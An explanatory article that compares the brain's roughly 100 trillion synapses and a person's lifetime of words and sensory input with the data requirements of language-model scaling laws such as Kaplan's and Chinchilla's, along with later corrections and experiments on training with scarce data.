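# The human brain's synapses and lifetime data compared with AI scaling laws

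## What do the scaling laws say about a network as large as the brain?

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well an artificial neural network will perform from its size and the data and computation used to train it. Researchers derived the best-known ones from language models, and AI developers use them to decide how large a model to build. On paper, the same calculation can be done for the human brain. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals, and a synapse seems to be the nearest biological counterpart of an adjustable number in a network. By these laws, the brain has far too many synapses for the amount of language a person hears and reads while growing up.

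Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, compared the brain with GPT-3, then a very large language model, in an interview for MIT Technology Review, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). He put the brain at about 100 trillion parameters, "or synapses", and GPT-3 at 175 billion. "People have a huge amount of parameters compared with the amount of data" they get, he said. He thought neural networks already coped surprisingly well with many parameters and little data, and that people did even better. Hinton didn't say how much data people get or give a rule for how much would be enough. Scaling laws provide such rules, but the amounts of data they call for in a network of this size differ by a factor of thousands.

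### Why size and data compete

A parameter is an adjustable number in a neural network, and N is the number of parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to improve the network's predictions of the next token in a text. A token is a unit of about three quarters of an English word, and D is the number of tokens used in training. The loss is the network's average prediction error on text it has not seen, measured here in nats per token, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 nats means that the network gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average.

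Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training an ordinary dense network, which uses all its parameters on every token, therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP for N parameters and D tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, doubling the number of parameters means halving the number of tokens. A network that is too small cannot represent all the patterns in the text, while one that is too large uses up the computation before it has trained on enough text. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss.

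### Two rules from 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell along smooth power laws as the models, the data or the computation grew. The work produced two rules about data, which are easy to confuse because both contain an exponent close to 0.74.

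For a computing budget C, the optimal model size N grew as about C^0.73 and the optimal amount of data D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the budget should build a model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, and the most efficient use of the budget was to stop training them well before the loss levelled off. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

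The other rule concerns overfitting, which happens when a network fits chance details of its training text and stops improving on new text. It gives the amount of text a network of a given size needs if training continues for as long as it helps, regardless of budget. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that D should be at least about 5,000 × N^0.74 to keep the harm from overfitting within the ordinary variation between training runs. A billion-parameter model would need about 22 billion tokens, and a model eight times larger would need about five times as many.

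The scaling laws eventually contradict each other. Under the compute-optimal rule, training data grows so slowly that, at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, the predicted loss falls below what that much text could support. According to the paper, the laws should fail at or before this point, though its estimate of the point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be a hundred times larger than a model at this point.

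### The Chinchilla law

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how best to split a compute budget between model size and training data, and got a different answer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split.

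First they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out, at every level of computation, the run with the lowest loss. Then they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. The losses traced a valley, and its floor marked the best size. Finally they fitted a single formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Minimising the total loss while holding compute, C = 6 × N × D, constant gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

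The three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that measure, the large models of the day were trained on too little text. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one for each parameter. In the only direct test at that scale, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

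### Why the laws disagreed, and a correction

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. The 2020 study had left out embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each item in the model's vocabulary. These are a negligible share of a large model but a big share of a small one, and many of the 2020 models were very small. Pearce and Song assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated 20 models in the 2020 size range and counted their parameters in the 2020 way. The exponent for N came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which set of constants they used. The earlier team would therefore have found an exponent close to 0.73 even if the later law was right.

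In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used over 900 training runs to move from one law to the other in stages. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 once they counted the computation in the network's last layer, and to 0.60 once they shortened the warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the adjustments gradually grow to full size. Tuning the optimizer's settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to the schedule on which the adjustments shrink later in training, but matching that schedule to each run only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57.

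The Chinchilla paper had a fault of its own, in the fitted formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The printed constants fitted those points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods and the way DeepMind had trained Chinchilla itself. Rounding caused part of the trouble. The rest came from the fitting program, which had stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors where it should have summed them. The corrected version is

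L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with the other two methods.

### What newer work recommends

The equal-proportions rule has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance held. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the true value of both exponents in the formula is one third, which would make N and D both grow as C^1/2. The ratio between them would then depend only on the fitted coefficients A and B.

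Those coefficients vary, so the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best number of tokens per parameter depends on how text is split into tokens, while the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly the same. The ratio also depends on architecture. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's law couples N and D. On a set of training runs known as Farseer, it predicted the loss with smaller errors than the Chinchilla formula did.

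Developers train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which Hoffmann and colleagues had already noted is considerably lower for a smaller model. On Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman calculated in August 2025 that the data per active parameter in downloadable models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio is much lower if all parameters are counted. In Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* table, DeepSeek-V3 has 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall. For the brain comparison, 20 remains a fair round number, and the brain would only fall further short of the higher ratios used in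 current practice.

### A network with 10^14 parameters

A network with one parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would have 10^14 parameters. Under the Chinchilla law, the compute-optimal amount of training data is 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 × 10^15 tokens. Training would take 6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, about two million times the computation used to train Chinchilla.

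The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood (eighteen years of sixteen-hour days contain about 105,000 hours). The scaling laws call for 2 × 10^15 tokens, about ten million times as many. The 200 million is a rough guess, and converting it from words to tokens would raise it by about a third, which hardly changes the comparison.

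The other rules give other shortfalls.

| Rule | Tokens for 10^14 parameters | Tokens per parameter | Shortfall against 2 × 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-optimal | 1.3 × 10^12 | 0.013 | 6,000 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 | 600,000 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected formula | 1.3 × 10^15 | 13 | 6 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 20 per parameter | 2 × 10^15 | 20 | 10 million times |
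| Hoffmann and colleagues, original formula, unrounded | 2.6 × 10^16 | 260 | 130 million times |

When Hinton spoke in 2020, the compute-optimal rule in use would have put the gap at a factor of a few thousand. The Chinchilla law made it more than a thousand times larger. The table also shows that the 2024 correction matters more when the law is extrapolated to the size of the brain. The change in constants that lowered Chinchilla's own ratio from 70 to 20 lowers the brain's from 260 to 13.

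At 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens suit a network of 10 million parameters. The brain has ten million times that many synapses, so by this ratio it is oversized for its data. With both human figures, the corrected formula gives a penalty of only 0.007 nats for too few parameters, compared with 1.9 nats for too little data.

Those decimals deserve little confidence, because the brain is far outside the range of models used to fit the formula. The largest model for which Hoffmann and colleagues projected a data requirement had 10 trillion parameters, about 600 times more than any model they trained for the fit, and the brain is ten times larger still. Human lifetime data, by contrast, falls below the range, since their smallest training runs used 5 billion tokens. The formula is also least reliable for networks with many parameters and very little text. Besiroglu and colleagues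 excluded five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were much higher than those of comparable runs. The brain's ratio, with 200 million words and 100 trillion synapses, is 0.000002.

Even if the law were off by a factor of 100, the gap would still be a factor of 100,000. The inputs are more uncertain than the law, because the figure of ten million treats each synapse as one parameter and counts only words as a person's data, leaving out everything else the senses take in.

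## Can synapses and experience be counted in the same units as parameters and tokens?

The figure of 100 trillion synapses is based on counts in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and is probably too low for the whole brain. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex alone, with a spread of about 17% between brains, based on five young men's brains examined after death. The study estimated the volume of four regions of the neocortex, counted synapses in small samples under an electron microscope, and multiplied density by volume. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a figure of 150 trillion.

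Newer microscopy supports this. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in one part of the human cortex and cites 0.49 for another. If the whole cortex had densities in this range, its roughly 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter would hold 200 to 250 trillion synapses. Some higher figures have weaker support. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 360 trillion, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but a note on the entry says the cited source doesn't contain that number.

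*Scale of the Human Brain*, by the research group AI Impacts, found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, so it extrapolated from the cortex to the whole brain. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so it estimated that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the cortex, or 180 to 320 trillion. A count of 300 trillion would triple the shortage of data, which is a small change compared with a factor of ten million.

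Children have more densely packed synapses than adults, at least in the frontal cortex. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) compared 21 brains, from newborn to age 90, and found that density peaked at one to two years, about 50% above the adult average, then declined until 16. The timing is uncertain because only one of the brains was between 7 and 25 years old, according to *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment*. *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* puts the peak in middle to late childhood and says that about half of the synapses in the prefrontal cortex disappear during adolescence. On either account, this part of the brain is most densely connected while a person still has little experience, whereas an ordinary language model keeps the same number of parameters throughout training.

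### Is one synapse one parameter?

A synapse resembles a parameter in that learning changes its strength, which affects what the network does. One way to compare them is to measure how finely the brain can set a synapse. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, studied this using pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. A single nerve fibre there sometimes makes two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets them.

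In 17 such pairs, the two synapses were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of about 8%. Sizes across the whole sample ranged over a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that synapses could have at least 26 distinguishable strengths within this range, or 4.7 bits per synapse (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

Later estimates are mostly lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the same synapses into bins that didn't overlap and got 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* reports 2.7 bits in a neighbouring region, the dentate gyrus, rising to 3.7 after the researchers induced a lasting strengthening of the synapses. A reanalysis, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, put the figure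 before strengthening at 2 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals and brain regions.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much factual knowledge language models can store per parameter. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, with random birth dates, universities and employers, and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to recall them as well as it did. The minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

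Bartol's 4.7 bits per synapse measures how precisely a synapse's strength can be set, while the language-model figure of 2 bits per parameter measures how much knowledge training stored, so the two can't be compared directly. A parameter typically takes up 16 bits of memory to hold those 2 bits of knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each parameter to 8 bits, the models lost nothing, but at 4 bits their knowledge fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A synapse, with 2 to 5 bits of precision, looks most like one of these coarsely rounded parameters. Theoretical models of recognition memory provide a better comparison for the 2 bits of knowledge, and they store roughly 1 bit per synapse according to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024). In terms of storage, one synapse is therefore equivalent to one parameter to within a factor of a few.

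Neurons also compute, as well as storing information. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed 5 to 8 layers to do it well. If one neuron does the work of a whole network, counting its synapses might understate the brain's size. But according to an essay on the forum LessWrong about the data efficiency of deep learning, nobody tested the reverse, how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and the overhead for one neuron might not carry over to a large circuit. Much of the simulated detail may also do nothing useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, compares the neuron to a transistor, whose physics takes 22 parameters to describe even though a computer only uses it as a switch.

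Weight sharing, by contrast, makes a synapse worth less than a parameter. Many image-recognition networks learn one small filter, say for a vertical edge, and apply it at every position in the picture. A 3 × 3 pixel filter needs only 9 parameters to cover all of the roughly 50,000 positions in a 224 × 224 image. The visual cortex can't copy a synapse from one place to another, so it needs a separate circuit for each position, or about 450,000 synapses for the same job. Each circuit also has to learn from its own patch of the scene, while the shared filter learns from all of them. For the brain as a whole, the correction is probably small, because the early visual areas, where this duplication is most obvious, contain only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

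### How much data does a lifetime contain?

The number of words a person encounters is easier to estimate. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) uses a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the speech around a child, which comes to about 200 million by age 20. Children who hear little speech may get only about 30 million by the same age, while someone who reads two or three books a week for much of their youth could reach 400 million. If words are the right thing to count, Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, applied to synapses, would require from 5 million to nearly 70 million times as many words as a person gets.

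But most of the brain isn't devoted to language, and children learn from what they see. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much visual data a child takes in by the age of four. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second each and 16,000 waking hours, which gave about 1.15 petabytes. A training set of 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes each, is 20 terabytes, so on these figures the four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the language model.

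LeCun's rate of 10 bytes per second per fibre was too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second through a million fibres, or 10 bits per fibre. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the LessWrong essay counted the second eye as adding only a fifth more information. Together, these corrections cut the rate by a factor of 13. At the corrected rate, a twelve-year-old would have received about 2.4 × 10^15 bits through the eyes. That is still about 4 times the storage size of a training set of 4 × 10^13 tokens, which is near the top of the range for open models in 2026. It is 15 times the training set's information content, assuming roughly 4 bits per token.

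The choice of unit matters far more than any of these corrections. The table shows five different counts of experience, each divided by 10^14 synapses.

| What counts as one data point | Count | Per synapse | Compared with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word heard or read by adulthood | 2 × 10^8 | 0.000002 | 10 million times too few |
| A second of life | 10^9 | 0.00001 | 2 million times too few |
| An eye fixation | 10^10 | 0.0001 | 200,000 times too few |
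| A multimodal token | 10^11 | 0.001 | 20,000 times too few |
| A bit from the eyes | 10^16 | 100 | 5 times more than enough |

A person reaches a billion seconds at age 31. Fixations are the brief stops the eyes make several times a second, and Hinton used this round lifetime count of them in connection with a test on images of digits. Multimodal tokens represent pieces of images and sound as well as text, and 10^11 is towards the upper end of the range Dwarkesh Patel gives for a childhood in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The last row assumes 10 million bits per second for a billion waking seconds, which a person reaches at about age 48.

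The surplus in the last row may disappear when bits are converted to tokens, because each token contains several bits. If each token takes 16 bits to store, 10^16 bits equal 6 tokens per synapse, about a third of the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. If each token carries 4 bits of information, they equal 25 tokens per synapse, which is close to that ratio. Patel's count implies that each multimodal token represents tens of thousands of bits from the optic nerve. Whether that much compression is reasonable depends on how much of the signal is useful for learning.

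People may use very little of the information their senses gather. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimated that the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second but that people act on only about 10. A fast typist, for example, produces around 10 characters of English a second, each carrying about 1 bit. Over a billion seconds, the first rate gives 10^18 bits, which is 500 times more than 20 bits for each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses. The second gives 10^10 bits, which is 200,000 times less. However, the second rate measures behaviour, and a person can learn from a scene without acting on it, so it puts no firm limit on what the brain learns.

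### People born blind or deaf

*The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, even though they receive much less sensory data. This is evidence against the idea that raw sensory data explains human intelligence. The paper also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but it gives no count, and signed conversation is language too.

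Byrnes makes a similar argument in a comment on the LessWrong essay. He recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%. Someone born deafblind would then receive less than 0.5% of the usual amount. In the table's terms, that is a fortieth of the Chinchilla ratio or less, compared with the usual five times, yet deafblind people are apparently no worse at learning in general. He also thinks a comparison that counts human vision should count the images AI models train on.

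Touch and movement seem to teach much of what sight does. A blind child can learn what a cup is by handling it, and the LessWrong essay seems right that a child learns most of what a word means from nonverbal experience and attaches the word afterwards. But if a few channels can replace a visual stream a hundred times larger, most of the visual stream was redundant, and 10^16 is not a good count of the brain's training data.

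### The ratio depends on the unit

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in a 2021 exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had reasoned from a chart of Kaplan's laws, where the best ratio of data to parameters was about one to one. He took the brain to have about 10^15 parameters. If it needed that many, he argued, it should also need about 10^15 data points, because with fewer, a smaller brain would do just as well. A lifetime of 10^9 seconds fell far short of that.

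Nostalgebraist replied that the one-to-one ratio came from an arbitrary choice to count each token as a data point. A language model of the time processed about 1,000 tokens per pass, and one could equally count each pass as a data point. The chart would look the same except for the numbers on the data axis, and a brain with 10^15 parameters would then need only 10^12 data points.

In the Chinchilla formula, the loss from limited data is B/D^β, where D is the number of tokens. If each data point is instead k tokens, then D = kD′, where D′ is the number of data points, and the term becomes (B/k^β)/D′^β. The exponent β is unchanged, so the law still predicts how fast the loss falls as data grows and how to divide a larger budget between parameters and data. The coefficient changes, and so does the best ratio of data to parameters. With k = 1,000, Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter becomes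 0.02 data points per parameter.

Choosing a common unit only partly solves the problem. Two learning systems can have the same scaling exponents but very different coefficients, so that one needs far more data per parameter than the other. The best ratio of data to parameters differs even among language models, so a ratio fitted to transformers trained on text can't be applied to a brain that learns by looking, moving and talking.

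A transformer with 10^14 parameters, trained on the 200 million words a person meets, would still be vastly oversized for its data under the Chinchilla law. Counting the words in another unit wouldn't change that, as long as the law used the same unit. The largest open models have also trained on roughly 200,000 times as many tokens as a person meets words, a difference that doesn't depend on synapses. But the transformer result doesn't show that the brain is oversized too. To find the best ratio of size to experience for a brain, researchers would have to measure how its errors fall as size and experience vary separately, and no such measurements exist for people.

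## Does the brain's size explain how it learns from so little data?

The brain's size may help explain how people learn from so little data, but scaling laws suggest it isn't the whole explanation. They predict that a larger network needs less data to reach the same loss, but that this benefit eventually runs out. Experiments with about as much text as a person encounters in a lifetime fit these predictions, though they don't rule out that very large networks could learn from that little data if trained in ways nobody has tried.

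### Two kinds of excess

A network is oversized for its data if training a smaller network on more data, with the same computation, would have given a lower loss. It is overparameterized if it could fit its training data exactly, even with random labels. Under the Chinchilla law, a language model is oversized when it has more than one parameter per 20 tokens. It would need far more parameters than that to memorize random tokens. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, so at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 8 parameters to store each token.

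The brain has 500,000 synapses for every word a person encounters, which puts it past both thresholds. If the data is instead the raw signal from the eyes, the brain isn't overparameterized, because at roughly 1 bit per synapse it could store only 1% of the 10^16 bits the eyes deliver.

Making a network too large for its data wastes computation but doesn't in itself raise the loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, the limited size of a brain-sized network trained on a person's 200 million words adds almost nothing to its loss. A network 2,500 times smaller, with 40 billion parameters, would do almost as well, because its limited size would add only 0.1 nats. Doubling the number of words would lower the loss by 0.34 nats, several times the reduction from all the extra parameters.

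Some facts about real brains fit this picture. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), notes that brain volume has a surprisingly small effect on intelligence and that people can cope with losing a whole hemisphere early in development. By the formula, halving a network of this size would add only 0.002 nats to its loss. But any system with spare capacity would tolerate such damage, so this is weak evidence for the law.

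### What evolution paid for

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued in an online discussion that Chinchilla scaling already suggests "the human brain is too big for our lifetime data". He was replying to the idea that people could become much more intelligent if their brains could outgrow the birth canal. He pointed out that whales and elephants face little limit on size, yet their brains levelled off at similar numbers of neurons and synapses.

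The law finds the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Evolution had no fixed amount to divide, so the law doesn't show that the brain's size was an evolutionary mistake. Kokotajlo argues that brain size and training time mattered separately in evolution, and that the environment set the trade-off between them. Brain tissue uses energy and makes birth harder, while a longer childhood delays reproduction. If a longer childhood reduced fitness more than extra brain tissue did, natural selection could favour a brain well above the compute-optimal size.

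This explains why a brain might be somewhat oversized, but a factor of ten million is harder to explain. Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy, and according to the formula nearly all of it would bring almost no benefit. Either the number of words is a poor measure of the brain's data, or the brain gets more from its size than the formula predicts.

In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) used scaling laws to suggest why human brains didn't grow larger. Training computation grows with the square of a network's size, because a network twice as large also needs twice the data. Gros reasoned that if an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years.

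This leaves out the larger brain's extra computing power. Synapses work in parallel, so a brain with twice as many does about twice as many operations per second. It would finish four times the computation in twice the time, or 30 years, which is also how long it would take to gather twice the experience. The 30-year figure assumes that the larger brain has to keep to the compute-optimal ratio. The Chinchilla formula predicts that, with only 15 years of experience, the larger brain would do very slightly better than the ordinary one.

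Gros also expects the larger brain to lag for its first 40 or 50 years, because performance tends to stay flat for most of training. But Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models learned more from each token. Gwern observes that intelligent animals, including primates, whales, elephants and birds, tend to have long childhoods. That fits the weaker claim that capable brains need more experience, but it doesn't support a fourfold rule. Gros allows that energy costs may have set the limit instead.

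### The case for a large brain

If larger networks learn more from each token, a learner with a fixed supply of data should be as large as its other constraints allow. Lifespan limits how much experience a person can learn from, so a very large brain could suit a human even though a similarly oversized network would be a poor use of an AI developer's computing budget.

A model with far more parameters than training examples risks overfitting. Geoffrey Hinton described a test of this in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He counted each of a lifetime's 10 billion eye fixations as one training example, which gives the brain at least 10,000 synapses per example. He then trained a network with roughly the same ratio, about half a billion parameters, on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

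The network worked. Hinton said this was because it quickly stopped making errors on the training images and so stopped learning before it could overfit. He found it "very weird" that a network that can memorize random labels will find the real structure in data when there is some.

The test shows that a ratio like the brain's doesn't prevent learning, but not that it helps, since Hinton gave no accuracy figure and no comparison with a smaller network. Handwritten digits are also an easy problem.

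### What an infinitely large network would gain

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the brain's size can't explain why humans need less data than AI models. He takes a compute-optimal model and asks how much less data it would need to reach the same loss if it had infinitely many parameters.

At the compute-optimal point, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the loss from limited size is β/α times the loss from limited data. Together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large network has no loss from limited size, so it can afford a larger loss from limited data. If it matches the original model with only D′ tokens, then B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and the saving is

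D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original Chinchilla constants reduce the data needed by a factor of 8.5, and the corrected ones by 7.1. If both exponents are one third, the factor is exactly 8. Patel rounds this to about 10. According to the original formula, an infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million words would therefore predict text no better than a 70-million-parameter model trained on 1.7 billion tokens.

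Patel estimates that AI systems need thousands to millions of times as much data as humans. The upper end comes from comparing the words a person encounters with the tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train leading models. His estimate for driving is lower: a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if the previous 16 years of life count as training, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

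The saving would be larger if he had started from current models. Recent open models train on about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, so their limited size causes a larger share of their loss. For these models, the same calculation gives a saving of 45 to 50 times, still far short of thousands.

Loss is also a problematic measure of the human advantage. As Gwern notes, even small language models seem to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at many other tasks. The formula gives the amount of text a network needs to reach a given loss, but not the loss that corresponds to human ability.

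### Gwern's reply

Gwern objected that the Chinchilla law describes one way of training, chosen to save computation, and gives only a loose lower bound on how efficiently networks could learn from data if trained in other ways. Developers had plenty of text, so they had little reason to look for methods that need less of it.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. Gwern thinks ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that predicts well, which relies heavily on memorization. Large steps might throw the network out of such a solution, and its size would give it smooth routes to a better one.

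This idea is modeled on "grokking", which researchers have seen in small networks learning arithmetic. The network first memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes finds a general method and solves the new ones too. Gwern suggests looking for a similar change on hard arithmetic problems before attempting a large language model, because average results could hide it.

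Nobody has tested the proposal at close to the intended size, but researchers have tested the broader claim that a scaling law fitted to compute-optimal training stops holding when data is scarce and computation is plentiful.

### Experiments with a human amount of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. When they repeated the text with ordinary settings, the models eventually overfitted, and the largest did worse than one with 600 million parameters. They then strengthened weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorization harder. With weight decay at up to 30 times the usual strength, larger models consistently did better. Ordinary settings would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter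 model trained this way.

They gained more from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. They extrapolated that infinitely many models of infinite size would cut it by a factor of 5.17.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain. An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion.

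| Experiment | Different tokens | Total parameters | Reduction in data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 2.09 times |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | 7 billion | 3.75 times |
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated limit | 200 million | infinite | 5.17 times |
| Q Labs, ensemble | 100 million | 18 billion | 10 times |

Patel's range runs from thousands to millions, and a tenfold saving would lower it to between hundreds and hundreds of thousands. The saving over a single pass through the text would be larger, because Kim and colleagues compared their results with a recipe that already repeated the text and used the best model size for it. When they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, an ensemble using 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

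*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training method can determine whether a larger model does better on limited data. After one pass through 100 million tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 5.30, worse than the 4.87 of a 72-million-parameter model. With repeated text and strong weight decay, the larger model reached 3.34 and the smaller one 3.62.

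They also found that the form of the Chinchilla law fails here. The law adds separate terms for size and data, so extra text should help small and large models equally. Across 20 combinations of model size and data, from 100 to 400 million tokens, extra text helped large models more. Their alternative, SoftQ, combines the two terms before taking a power:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of different tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the loss switches from being limited by size to being limited by data. Xu and colleagues used the smaller datasets to predict the results for 400 million tokens. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

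Gwern was therefore right that the compute-optimal law doesn't apply to this kind of training, and neither does Patel's exact factor. But the new results give little evidence that a much larger single network would close the gap. In Kim and colleagues' work, going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinity raised the predicted saving only from 2.09 to 2.29 times. SoftQ likewise predicts that an infinitely large model trained on 100 million tokens would improve on the 1.4-billion-parameter one by about 0.04 nats.

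Greater size also makes overfitting harder to control. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the harm from training repeatedly on the same text grows with the number of parameters per unique token. Strong weight decay cut this harm by about 70%. Their main experiments used models with at most 20 parameters per unique token, compared with the brain's 500,000 synapses per word, so a brain-sized network might need far stronger protection against overfitting.

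In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that enlarging a model speeds up overfitting, while adding models to an ensemble usually reduces it. As they increased computation with 100 million tokens of data, their recipe soon put most of the extra computation into more models. It reached a loss below 3.20, compared with 3.35 for the best result from an earlier recipe.

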